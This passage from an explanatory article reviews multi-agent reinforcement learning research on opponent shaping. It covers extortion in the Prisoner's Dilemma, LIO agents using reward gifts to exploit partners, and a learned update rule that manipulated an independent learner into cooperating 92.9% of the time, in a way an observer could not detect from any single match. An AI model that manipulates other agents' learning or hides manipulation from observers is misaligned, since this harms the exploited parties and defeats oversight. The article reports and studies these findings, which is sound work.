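A co-player that always defects against the extortioner ends up with 1 per round. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets about 3.73. The co-player therefore does best by cooperating, even though it gets about half as much as the extortioner.

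The researchers tested their explanation one stage at a time. They first trained an agent only against the fixed players, and it learned to identify each one and adapt within the episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting this adaptation. With the prediction-based algorithm, the extortioner earned about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 from mutual cooperation but still more than its opponent. With A2C, it earned about 1.25.

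Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the episode, and the weight updates reinforced the change until both cooperated. This required the players to adapt, because two players that stuck to the Press–Dyson rule would end up defecting permanently, as neither cooperates after mutual defection. The last stage was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection.

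The researchers argue that the result could extend to foundation models, which also learn in context and train on varied behaviour. So far, the evidence comes from small networks playing a single two-player game in which players immediately see every defection.

The step from extortion to cooperation also has a mixed record elsewhere. The explanation comes from COALA-PG, a 2025 method with no public code, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to rebuild. Their version learned to shape independent learners, as the original had, but they could not reproduce its results from training in a mixed population. Their reconstruction may be at fault. (They also found that the published formula for Reciprocators failed their test in all eight runs, while the released code passed in all eight.)

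### Co-players who can be manipulated

A prosocial agent helps its co-player because the co-player's reward is part of what it maximises, whereas a shaping agent maximises only its own return. The co-player's rewards matter to a shaping agent because they determine what the co-player will learn. The shaping agent therefore has no reason to keep helping once the co-player has learned the intended behaviour, or to ensure that the co-player benefits.

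This is visible in the version of Escape Room where only one agent could use the door. Yang and colleagues gave that agent LIO and made its partner an ordinary learner. The pair's total reward came close to the maximum of 9, but the partner averaged below zero even with the gifts, and it could have had zero by staying where it was. Early gifts had taught it to pull the lever. By the time the gifts no longer made up for the penalty of 1 for pulling it, the partner was exploring too little to discover that it should stop.

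Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner cooperated in return for gifts of reward while the LIO agent defected, so their joint payoff was near −3 instead of the −2 from mutual cooperation. The researchers acknowledge that preventing agents from using gifts to exploit others is an open problem. Recipients in their setup also cannot refuse a gift.

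An agent can do worse damage without giving up any reward. Lee and colleagues trained a network to act as an agent's learning rule. After every match of 20 rounds, the network takes the agent's experience as input and changes the agent's policy to maximise its return over many matches. During play, the network has access to the co-player's actions but not to the co-player's policy or rewards.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an independent learner facing this agent ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. Over 50 matches, the agent averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90. The learner would have done better under permanent mutual defection, so the agent was harsher than the Press–Dyson rule, under which a victim gains something by cooperating.

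This result depended on the agent changing its policy over the course of the matches. When the agent used its final policy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. An independent learner adjusts to its co-player's current policy as if it were permanent, and the agent exploited this. An observer could not detect the manipulation from any single match.

Influencing how another agent learns can also benefit that agent. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* calls its frozen switching agent a "cooperation teacher" because selfish partners that train against it learn to cooperate and so share in the gains.

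Agents that can shape others are harder to exploit. When two copies of Lee and colleagues' agent played each other, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against MFOS, the agent earned 1.73 per round and MFOS earned 2.00. Neither could exploit the other much, but both earned well below the 3 per round they would have earned by cooperating with each other.

Outcomes can get worse when both agents try to shape each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. MFOS and a related method, SHAPER, had trained only against independent learners, which they could force to swerve. Against each other they mostly crashed, earning 0.06 and 0.26 per round.

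A vulnerable agent could protect itself by ignoring its co-players' behaviour, but they would then have no reason to treat it well. In the February experiments, an agent's readiness to adapt let another agent extort it, but the same readiness also allowed two learning agents to reach cooperation.
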